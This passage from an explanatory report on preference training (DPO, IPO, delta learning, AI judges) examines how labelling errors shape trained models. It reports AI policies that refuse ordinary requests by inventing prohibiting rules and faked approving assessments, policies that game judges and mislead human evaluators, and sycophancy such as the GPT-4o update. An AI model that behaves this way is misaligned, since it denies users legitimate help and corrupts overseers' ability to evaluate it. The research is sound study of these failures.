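| Source of the pairs | Chosen answer longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many generators and a judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | 524 |
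| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |

The OLMo 2 pair has almost no length bias, but formatting can still help tell its two answers apart. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier given 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, scored 83% and 100% on the two model pairs tested. Guessing would score 50%.

### Does the shortcut harm the policy?

Curci and colleagues tested whether answers from a single pair of models make worse training data. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on the original OLMo 2 data and on five new datasets, each with answers to the same prompts from a different model pair. The original data raised the model's average score over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The single-pair datasets changed it by −0.14 points on average, ranging from −0.88 to +0.67. The largest difference was on IFEval, where the original data raised the score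 by 7.79 points and the single-pair datasets lowered it by an average of 0.31.

The policy still fitted the single-pair labels better. Across the team's runs, the share of pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranked in the same order as the label was about 27% higher with single pairs. The team considers this consistent with reward hacking, since the policy improved on the training objective but not on the benchmarks. But labels that follow one fixed rule may be easier to learn, and the team didn't test whether removing the formatting differences would restore the benchmark scores.

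One group of researchers added more models to generate answers without adding a judge. They ranked nine models by their scores on three benchmarks, sorted them into three tiers, and always labelled the answer from the higher-tier model as preferred.

| Change in average score | One model pair | Nine generators, no judge | Many generators and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
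| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

More generators helped three of the four policies, but always less than the judged data did. Variety may not explain all of the gains, because the nine-generator data was also built with a better ranking of the models than size alone. The gains were mostly on IFEval, one of the three benchmarks used for that ranking. A simpler version, with seven generators and the size rule, gave gains of 0.79, 1.21, 0.11 and 0.49 points in the same order.

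These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who also tested delta learning on an OLMo 2 model. When answers from Qwen 2.5 3B were preferred to answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, their 7-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for judged data. Curci and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 policy and never tried that pair of generators. They report that single-pair data often did severe damage at higher learning rates, so they searched among lower ones. A very low learning rate barely changes a model, which may be why many of their single-pair results are close to zero. An obvious next test would be to run the Qwen 2.5 pair on the smaller policy. For now, delta learning seems to depend heavily on the choice of models and settings.

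### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

Benchmark scores can also miss traits that a policy picks up from its generators. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, which they define as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They selected 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly. They then challenged each answer with one of 11 user messages, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

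| Version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.5% |
| After DPO on all pairs | 31.6% |
| After DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| After DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| After DPO on delta-learning pairs with reversed labels | 0.6% |
| After imitating the chosen answers | 21.3% |

The table uses the study's detailed results. The study's main text gives 35% rather than 38.1% for the delta-learning pairs. The rate stayed at 33.0% after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

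People can teach a model sycophancy by approving of answers that agree with them, but the Olmo 3 pairs don't obviously reward it. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn. Among those, the researchers found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none of the 11 rewarded the model for giving up a correct answer. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time.

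On the test, however, Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers, gave in to 13.6% of challenges, while Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, gave in to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more policies on answers from different pairs of Qwen, OLMo 2 and Llama models. For each pair of models, they divided the sycophancy rate of the one that wrote the chosen answers by the rate of the one that wrote the rejected answers. The natural logarithm of this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the policies' own sycophancy rates ($R^2$). The logarithm follows from the DPO loss, which rewards the policy for whatever the chosen model is proportionally more likely to write than the rejected model is.

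The OLMo 2 models help to test whether sycophancy was just a by-product of the policies learning from a larger, more able model, because the 7B version is more sycophantic than the 32B version (46.4% against 27.1%). Choosing the 7B model's answers raised the policy's sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 17.9%, while choosing the 32B model's answers left it at 11.9%, so size alone can't explain the increase.

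But the generators' sycophancy rates can't explain everything either, so other differences between the models must matter too. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B on this test (5.3% against 6.7%), yet training the policy to prefer the 14B model's answers over the 4B model's raised the policy's sycophancy rate to 24.5%.

Reversing the labels cut sycophancy to 0.6%, but it isn't a practical fix because the policy's accuracy on the full set of questions was only 39.3%, against 57.7% with the original labels. Part of the drop came from long-winded answers that ran out of space before giving a choice. The policy may have learned to write like Qwen3-0.6B in many ways, including standing by its answers.

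The rise in sycophancy also depends on how the user objects. When the challenge named a particular wrong option, Olmo 3 gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, so there was almost no room for an increase. The test also required an answer without an explanation, so the results may not reflect how a model behaves in ordinary conversation.

### Why filtering the pairs did not help

Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by deleting the pairs that might be responsible for it, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce it. They ranked the pairs by comparing each pair's effect inside the model with the overall change DPO produced. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour.

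They also looked for pairs that were especially good at teaching sycophancy. For each answer, they measured how much its log probability rose when a system prompt told the model to yield to social pressure, which is the logarithm of the ratio in the prompt-contrast formula. With Olmo 3's training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones. The same method did work on an older preference dataset without delta-learning pairs.

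Sycophancy rose with the number of delta-learning pairs, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so a developer would have to discard most of the data to remove the effect. For the same reason, someone who reads a sample of the pairs, or asks a judge to check them, is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

The contrast between the two answers matters more than the chosen answers alone. Imitating only the chosen answers raised the rate by about 9 points, less than half the increase from DPO on the same data. Six related methods that also contrast good and bad answers all produced rates above 32%.

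Tülu 3 provides a check on a different model. Its original DPO data, labelled by a GPT judge, lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%, so the prompts didn't cause the increase. All of these policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

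### Combining delta-learning and judged pairs

Ai2 got its best benchmark average for Olmo 3 Instruct by combining delta-learning and judged pairs. The model trained on both had a sycophancy rate of 31.6%, compared with 21.1% for judged pairs alone and 38.1% for delta-learning pairs alone. Adding judged pairs seems to have reduced this side effect of delta-learning while keeping the benchmark gains, but none of the benchmarks in Ettinger and colleagues' main results specifically tests whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure.

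Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe other side effects that developers noticed while building the recipe. Some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Some did better on tests of hallucination (made-up facts) but seemed to hallucinate more in use, and the paper mentions length bias as one cause. Geng and Lambert add that a model with a lower score before DPO could end up well ahead of one that started higher. A dataset that works well for one starting model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

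A judge doesn't completely remove the generators' influence. Training on GPT-judged pairs still raised Olmo 3's sycophancy by almost 9 points. Blank and colleagues suggest that the judge tends to choose answers from more capable models, which are often more sycophantic. Curci and colleagues' theory predicts that a varied pool won't help in this case, because the unwanted trait goes together with quality.

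Blank and colleagues recommend using generators with similar sycophancy rates for the chosen and rejected answers. Testing the generators takes less work than searching through hundreds of thousands of pairs, and it would have flagged the Qwen3 models behind Olmo 3's delta-learning data. However, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B would have passed the same test, and DPO on their answers still nearly doubled the policy's sycophancy rate. A developer who sets labels in advance therefore also needs to test the trained policy for unintended traits.

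## How do a labeller's errors become the trained model's behaviour?

If a policy fits its preference labels perfectly, it copies the labeller's preferences, including the mistaken ones. Random labelling errors mostly weaken what the policy learns, while systematic errors can teach it the opposite of what people want. If the labeller keeps scoring new answers from the policy during training, the policy may also learn to produce answers that the labeller misjudges in ways nobody knew about.

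### Random and consistent errors on one pair

If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, as in the earlier example, the DPO loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.85, the log-odds of the labels. If 20% of the labels flip at random, 62% of them favour A and the gap falls to 0.49, so the policy still learns to favour A, but less strongly.

For any flip rate $\varepsilon$, the share of labels that favour A changes from $p$ to $p'$, where

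$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Random flips shrink A's lead but can't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels.

If B is the longer answer and a judge's bias towards longer answers lowers A's share of the preferences to 40%, the gap becomes −0.41 and the policy learns to favour B.

| Source of the labels | Labels for A | Reward gap | Ideal change in the odds, β = 0.1 |
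|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 0.85 | About 4,800 to 1 toward A |
| People, with 20% of labels flipped at random | 62% | 0.49 | About 134 to 1 toward A |
| A judge that favours length | 40% | −0.41 | About 58 to 1 toward B |

The last column comes from dividing the gap by β, which gives the change in the log-odds of writing A rather than B. If the reference policy wrote both answers equally often, the ideal policy would write A about 4,800 times as often as B. A preference that 30% of people don't share would almost completely determine the output, even though the labels contain no errors. In practice, training usually stops long before the policy reaches such ratios.

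Adding more labels reduces only random errors. With the randomly flipped labels, the majority favours A about 80% of the time for 11 labels and more than 99% for 101. With the judge's labels, the majority favours B about 75% of the time for 11 labels and about 98% for 101. Most DPO datasets have only one label per pair, so any averaging happens across similar pairs. This averaging doesn't remove a judge's length bias, because the bias affects all of those pairs in the same way.

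A developer who knows the flip rate can calculate the original preference as (0.62 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.70. But the developer can't tell from the length-biased judge's labels that its 40% should be 70%.

### A judge that never hesitates

A judge that always picks the majority's answer can still teach the policy the wrong level of agreement. If people split 70 to 30 on one pair of answers and 99 to 1 on another, labels from many people would give reward gaps of 0.85 and 4.60, which are the log-odds of those splits. The judge gives both pairs a label of 100%, as a majority vote would, so the same calculation gives an infinite reward gap for both.

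Infinite targets also weaken DPO's pull toward the reference policy, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If the labels always favour A over B, the ideal policy never produces B, whatever the value of β, because the finite penalty for drifting from the reference policy can't offset an infinite reward gap.

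Human labels cause the same problem when there are few of them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of an answer that 80% of people prefer. Three people asked about it would all choose it 51% of the time, making the preference look unanimous in the data. With one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous. The policy can therefore overfit, learning the particular labels in the dataset too strongly at the expense of how people in general would choose.

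RLHF may be less prone to this problem in practice because it trains a separate reward model. Developers usually regularize that model to keep its scores moderate, so the penalty still has some influence over the policy. DPO lacks this safeguard because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early can partly compensate.

To remove the infinite targets, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote a more general objective:

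$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the source of the answers being compared, and $\Psi$ is a function that sets how much each preference probability is worth. If Bradley-Terry holds, choosing the log-odds for $\Psi$ gives the same ideal policy as DPO. Under the log-odds, a rise from 98% to 99% is worth about 18 times as much as one from 50% to 51%.

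Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead uses the probability itself, so every percentage point is worth the same. Its loss for a labelled pair is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}$$

The loss pushes the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed number (5 if β is 0.1) and penalises the policy for exceeding it. The table compares the ideal results for a prompt with only two possible answers, which appear equally often in the comparisons.

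| Labels for A | DPO's change in the odds toward A | IPO's change in the odds toward A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | None |
| 70% | 4,800 times | 7.4 times |
| 90% | 3.5 billion times | 55 times |
| 100% | No limit | 148 times |

A developer would normally choose a different β for each method, so the sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable. But only IPO's change has a limit, whatever the β.

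IPO corrects excessive confidence but does not correct bias. With the 40% from the judge that favours longer answers, it would still push the policy toward B by a factor of 2.7. A finite target also doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps its other abilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that both DPO and IPO did significantly worse on commonsense and maths tests after training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data. The paper proposes a rival method that kept its scores, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

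### What real training does differently

The calculations so far assume that the labeller's preferences fit a single score for each answer. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when they don't in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. If $f(y_1, y_2)$ is the gap between the scores of two answers, then for any three answers

$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0$$

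Real preferences can break this rule even when they rank the answers consistently. Suppose a labeller picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each 70% of the time. To satisfy the rule, the labeller would have to pick A over C about 84% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, DPO's best fit is 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C, which preserves the order but gets all three percentages wrong.

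If the preferences go in a circle, with the labeller instead preferring C over A 70% of the time, the best-fitting scores are all equal. DPO then learns no preference among the three answers, even though the labeller had a clear preference in each pair. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network can't remove this kind of error, because it comes from giving each answer one score.

A model can learn a preference without acting on it. DPO compares the policy with a reference policy, so it can shift every pair toward the better answer and still leave the worse one more common. For example, if the reference policy writes the worse answer 10,000 times as often as the better one, a shift of 4,800 to 1 toward the better answer still leaves the worse one about twice as common.

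Real training departs from the theory in other ways:

- The theory lets the policy fit each pair separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt. A taste for length learned from history questions may also affect cooking advice.
- Wills and colleagues assume that both answers in a pair come from the same source. Delta learning breaks this assumption, because the label depends on which model wrote the answer.

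Because training also stops early, the ideal solution is a better guide to the direction of a labeller's influence than to its size.

### Sycophancy from human approval

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues provided early evidence that human approval can make models sycophantic in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that people in the HH-RLHF comparisons were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a language model to score well on models of those preferences sometimes made its answers less truthful.

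*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) adds that the preference remained after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. The paper also works out when such a preference would make a trained model more sycophantic.

They start with prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Only a comparison between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model which kind is better. They measure the labellers' bias by averaging the log-odds over these mixed pairs:

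$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right]$$

If the preferences fit Bradley-Terry and there is enough data, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when $B$, the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, is positive. Suppose people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs, but prefer the correction 99% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the reward model would favour corrections on average, even though most people preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs. A few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones, but only if the dataset records how strong they were.

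Training then amplifies the bias. Suppose people prefer agreement 60% of the time in every mixed pair, and the starting model agrees with 20% of false beliefs. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy agrees with about 94%. If the starting model agrees with only 1%, that figure is 37%. If it never agrees, the rate stays at zero, because this training can only make existing answers more or less common. A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs before preference training is therefore better protected. The analysis concerns RLHF, but the same ideal solution applies to DPO under Bradley-Terry.

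Shapira and colleagues also looked for this bias in public reward models. They took factual questions and either added a false belief, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

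The reward models therefore scored truthful answers higher on most prompts. On the prompts where they scored agreement higher, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and picking from a larger number increased it further. On the other prompts, the same procedure reduced it. The experiment didn't trace the finished reward models' scores back to individual labels, so it can't show how much of the bias came from people.

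Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers might reward answers that agree with the user. A labeller may find such an answer more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. The labeller may also share the user's mistaken belief, which is most likely when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. They predict that models would be less sycophantic if different people did these two jobs, but they haven't tested this.

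They also think their analysis supports using feedback that doesn't come from people. The delta-learning results are a reason for caution, since the choice of response generators made Olmo 3 more sycophantic without any human labels.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a widely used product involved feedback from ordinary users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

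An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help shape the model's behaviour. It says the update relied too heavily on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's follow-up explanation that the update added these ratings as a new reward signal. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes also weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

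A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at that moment. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may approve of an enthusiastic yes and regret it a month later. Same-day ratings consistently miss this regret, so collecting more of them can't remove the error.

OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company had asked testers to look at tone and style but hadn't told them explicitly to look for sycophancy. Some said the model seemed slightly "off", but favourable results from A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions, helped persuade OpenAI to release it anyway. User approval had also helped train the model, so the A/B tests shared the training signal's bias and couldn't reveal it.

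The episode is weaker evidence about DPO than about the effects of training on short-term approval. The new signal was a reward based on ratings of single answers, which standard DPO can't use. The update also made several changes at once, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. However, a company that used DPO to train a model on users' choices between two answers would be collecting the same kind of short-term approval.

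### Answers that persuade the evaluator

An evaluator can also reward a wrong answer because it looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied this using reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. RLHF made the models better at persuading human evaluators than at answering correctly. The evaluators missed errors rather than preferring wrong answers, so training rewarded whatever made the errors harder to notice.

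A later experiment found a more extreme version of this with AI evaluators. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied what policies learn from an imperfect judge. Measuring the results required a second, more trusted judge, so the experiment used gpt-oss-120b, the model that labelled the pairs for LLM-jp-4, and treated its verdicts as the gold standard.

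The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold-standard judge scored answers from Tülu 3's DPO dataset from 0 to 9, replacing the original labels.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning.
3. Each small judge supplied the reward for training three policies with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps.
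4. The gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the highest possible score from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and adding a penalty for drifting from the reference policy didn't prevent it either.

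Policies trained with the reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their scores from the gold-standard judge kept improving, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when the researchers checked more than 100 answers from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found the same strategy in all of them. The policy refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about good habits, by making up a rule that prohibited each one. It then added text that looked like an independent assessment and praised the refusal.

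The gold-standard judge accepted the invented rules and gave high scores. After seeing earlier attempts at manipulation, the researchers had already added instructions against it to the judge's prompt. They tried several more changes aimed at this trick, but it still worked.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but 39.1% on difficult general requests.

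Another version used a judge that compared two answers at a time, as a labeller for DPO does. The resulting policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult requests, where o3 scored 86.8%. It did answer each request, but it also added requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and marked the other answer down for ignoring them.

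The two Qwen-based policies didn't reach the same level on the benchmark, so the outcome also depends on the starting model. But one success shows that a high win rate from a strong judge can be meaningless.

### Why a judge's accuracy didn't predict the outcome

As with the checklist judges, a small judge's agreement with a trusted one on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what the policies would learn. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement.

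| Small judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Policies' final scores from the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, learned to reason without examples from the gold-standard judge | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

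The judge in the fourth row had the lowest agreement, yet the policies trained with it were among the highest-scoring. Rubrics made the 14-billion-parameter judge more accurate but didn't stop the reward hacking. In a fixed test, the judge rates answers that other models have already written, but during training the policy generates new answers and moves toward those the judge overrates.

Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that a small judge needs access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning to work well. Shared weaknesses could also explain the results. A small judge that copies a larger judge's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too, so an answer that fools one is likely to fool the other. In the top three rows, the policies found weaknesses that only the small judge had, and the gold-standard judge exposed them. In the bottom two, the judges shared at least some of the weaknesses,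 and people had to read the answers to notice them.

### What carries over to a fixed DPO dataset

Offline DPO should be less exposed to this kind of reward hacking, just as it is less exposed to verifier exploits. LLM-jp-4's policies, for example, generated all their answers before DPO began, and a manipulative strategy that took around 1,000 updates to develop is unlikely to appear in those answers by chance.

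The risk probably grows with each round in which the policy writes new answers for the same judge. But Liu, Yu and colleagues tested neither offline nor online DPO, so their results don't measure the size of the risk.

Ordinary biases carry over to the trained model more directly. If a judge favours long answers, the policy can learn that bias without experimenting, because the pool already contains long and short answers. With a fixed dataset, a developer should probably worry more about these biases than about elaborate deception.

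In both cases, a judge's errors can also distort how developers measure success. Many DPO studies report win rates from an LLM judge, which can overrate a model however it was trained. Using a different judge for the final test is sensible, but GPT-4.1 also overrated answers that a policy had developed against a Qwen judge, although a person who read ten of them would have seen the problem.

### When the labels contain opinions

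Some labels express an opinion, with no correct answer to judge them against. If more of the labellers belong to one group than another, the policy may learn that group's opinions more strongly than their share of the data would suggest. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*

The team used survey questions on which two groups' majorities gave different answers. The groups differed by political party (200 questions), education (156) or religion (104). For each comparison, the team built 11 training sets in which the share of examples reflecting the first group's opinions rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They reworded the questions so that the models never trained on the exact wording used in the tests.

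Three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, went through supervised fine-tuning. Some were then trained with DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, excluding answers that match neither group. If 70% of the examples reflect the first group and the agreement score is 0.85, the model has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

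All the training methods amplified the imbalance on questions the training data covered. Supervised fine-tuning and the sequences that ended in DPO amplified it more than the sequences that ended in GRPO. The score counts only the model's most probable answer, which could exaggerate the effect, but the pattern remained when the team used the full probabilities. On questions the training data didn't cover, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. Having the models reason before answering reduced the amplification.

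Running DPO before GRPO gave the least amplification, and the reverse order gave much more. The team suggests that DPO makes a model so confident that it gives nearly the same answer every time, which leaves a later GRPO stage little to learn from. DPO after GRPO doesn't have this problem, because its preference pairs supply the contrast.

### Why balanced labels may not restore balance

A developer who finds that a model favours one of two groups might train it on equal numbers of labels from each. To test this, Liu, Xu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to give Llama-3.1-8B a range of political leanings, then tried to remove them.

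A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought models back to neutral from every starting point, using a training set in which each party supplied between 40% and 60% of the opinions. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. It brought a strongly partisan model back to neutral only when a clear majority of the opinions in the data came from the other party.

The DPO loss probably explains this. Balanced labels have log-odds of zero, so the policy should keep the reference policy's relative preference between the two answers. If the reference policy leans toward one party, balanced labels train the policy to keep that lean.

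Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives one party's answer nine times as often as the other's. To make the two answers equally common, an ideal DPO run would need about 55% of its labels to favour the other party. If the ratio were 999 to 1, it would need about 67%. These figures come from the formula, not from the experiment, but they match the experiment's finding that a stronger initial leaning takes more opposing labels to offset it.

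When training included GRPO, sometimes no mixture could restore neutrality. Using both DPO and GRPO after supervised fine-tuning preserved more of the model's original leaning than using either alone. A developer who wants to change a model's opinions may therefore have to do it before preference training, or use more supervised examples.

Two models with the same score can also differ in how easily an instruction changes their answers. In one test, models were told to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among models with one later training stage, those that leaned Democratic throughout changed 14% of the relevant answers, while those that had been neutral before the last stage changed 39%.

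Reversing a model's political leaning seems to leave the old one partly in place. When the changes from the last training stage were scaled down, models that had switched from Republican to Democratic opinions reversed 59% of the relevant answers, compared with only 1% for models that had been Democratic throughout. A single test after DPO would have missed this difference.

The opinions also spread to other models through data that contained no opinions. The team had the trained Llama models (the teachers) answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, on commonsense, general knowledge and maths. Smaller models (the students) then learned to imitate those answers. In every combination the team tried, when two teachers had opposite leanings, their students differed in the same direction. The gap between students was smallest when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning directly as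 the teachers' last stage, and largest when GRPO did.

This was imitation, not preference training, so it doesn't show that a judge passes on its politics by labelling maths answers. But it resembles how sycophancy spread from Olmo 3's generators through pairs that looked neutral. The models' scores on general benchmarks didn't change systematically with the mixture of opinions, so a developer who checked only those scores would have had no reason to suspect the opinions had changed.

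## How can a few human labels correct many AI labels?

A developer who has many AI labels and a few human ones can use the human labels to measure the AI judge's bias and subtract it. Simply pooling the two sets leaves most of the bias in place, because the AI labels outnumber the human ones.

Suppose again that 70% of people prefer answer A to the longer answer B, while a judge that favours length picks A only 40% of the time. If the developer pools 500 human labels with 10,000 AI labels, A gets 41.4% of them and DPO still trains the policy to favour B. If people supply a fifth of the labels, A gets 46%. People would have to supply more than a third for A to get a majority. Adding more AI labels makes the problem worse, because it moves A's share closer to the judge's 40%.

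### Measuring the judge's error

The alternative is to have people and the judge label some of the same pairs. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. The judge picks the longer answer in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, the judge and a person both choose. They disagree on 50 of these pairs. In 45 the judge picked the longer answer and the person the shorter one, and in 5 it was the other way round. The judge therefore picked the longer answer 40 times too often, which is 8 points, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%. In symbols,

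$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI only}} \hat Z_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} \big(\hat Z_i - Z_i\big)$$

where $\hat Z$ is the judge's choice and $Z$ the person's, each 1 for the longer answer and 0 for the shorter, $N$ is 10,000 and $n$ is 500.

The difference $\hat Z - Z$ is zero whenever the two agree, so a judge that seldom disagrees with people adds little uncertainty. The variance of the estimate is

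$$\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.10 - 0.08^2}{500} \approx 0.00021$$

which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 2.2 points. Matching the corrected estimate with human labels alone would take about 1,200 of them. Almost 90% of the remaining variance comes from the 500 shared pairs, so collecting more AI labels would hardly help.

A less reliable judge removes this advantage:

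| | Judge disagrees on 10% of pairs | Judge disagrees on 25% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate is too high by | 8 points | 11 points |
| Corrected estimate | 54% | 51% |
| Standard error | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Human labels needed for the same precision | About 1,200 | About 500 |

In the right-hand column, the correction still removes the bias, but the estimate is no more precise than one from the 500 human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the AI labels count. Giving them half weight in both parts of the formula would make the second estimate about as precise as one from 660 human labels.

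Real AI judges can disagree with people more often than this. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 disagreed with people's choices in 31.66% of comparisons from a dataset of about 55,000. At that rate, the simple correction would be less precise than the human labels alone. Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences between people, but it still adds to the variance. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the model and people will agree, and using it to filter the AI labels.

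### Correcting the DPO loss

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the whole DPO loss, in a method they call debiased DPO:

1. People label $n$ pairs, and the judge labels the same pairs.
2. The judge labels a larger number, $N$, of other pairs.
3. The developer computes the DPO loss on those $N$ AI labels.
4. On the shared pairs, the developer computes the loss twice, once with the judge's labels and once with people's. The average difference estimates how far AI labels shift the loss.
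5. The developer subtracts this shift and trains the policy on what remains.

Writing $\ell_i(\pi; Z)$ for the DPO loss on pair $i$ with label $Z$, the corrected loss is

$$\hat L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI only}} \ell_i(\pi; \hat Z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} w_i\big[\ell_i(\pi; \hat Z_i) - \ell_i(\pi; Z_i)\big]$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 if both sets of answers come from the same source. The bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree. When they disagree, it equals the policy's margin in favour of the person's choice, so subtracting it rewards the policy for widening that margin. In the example with answers A and B, the correction moves the ideal reward gap from the judge's value of −0.41 to the value for people's labels, 0.85.

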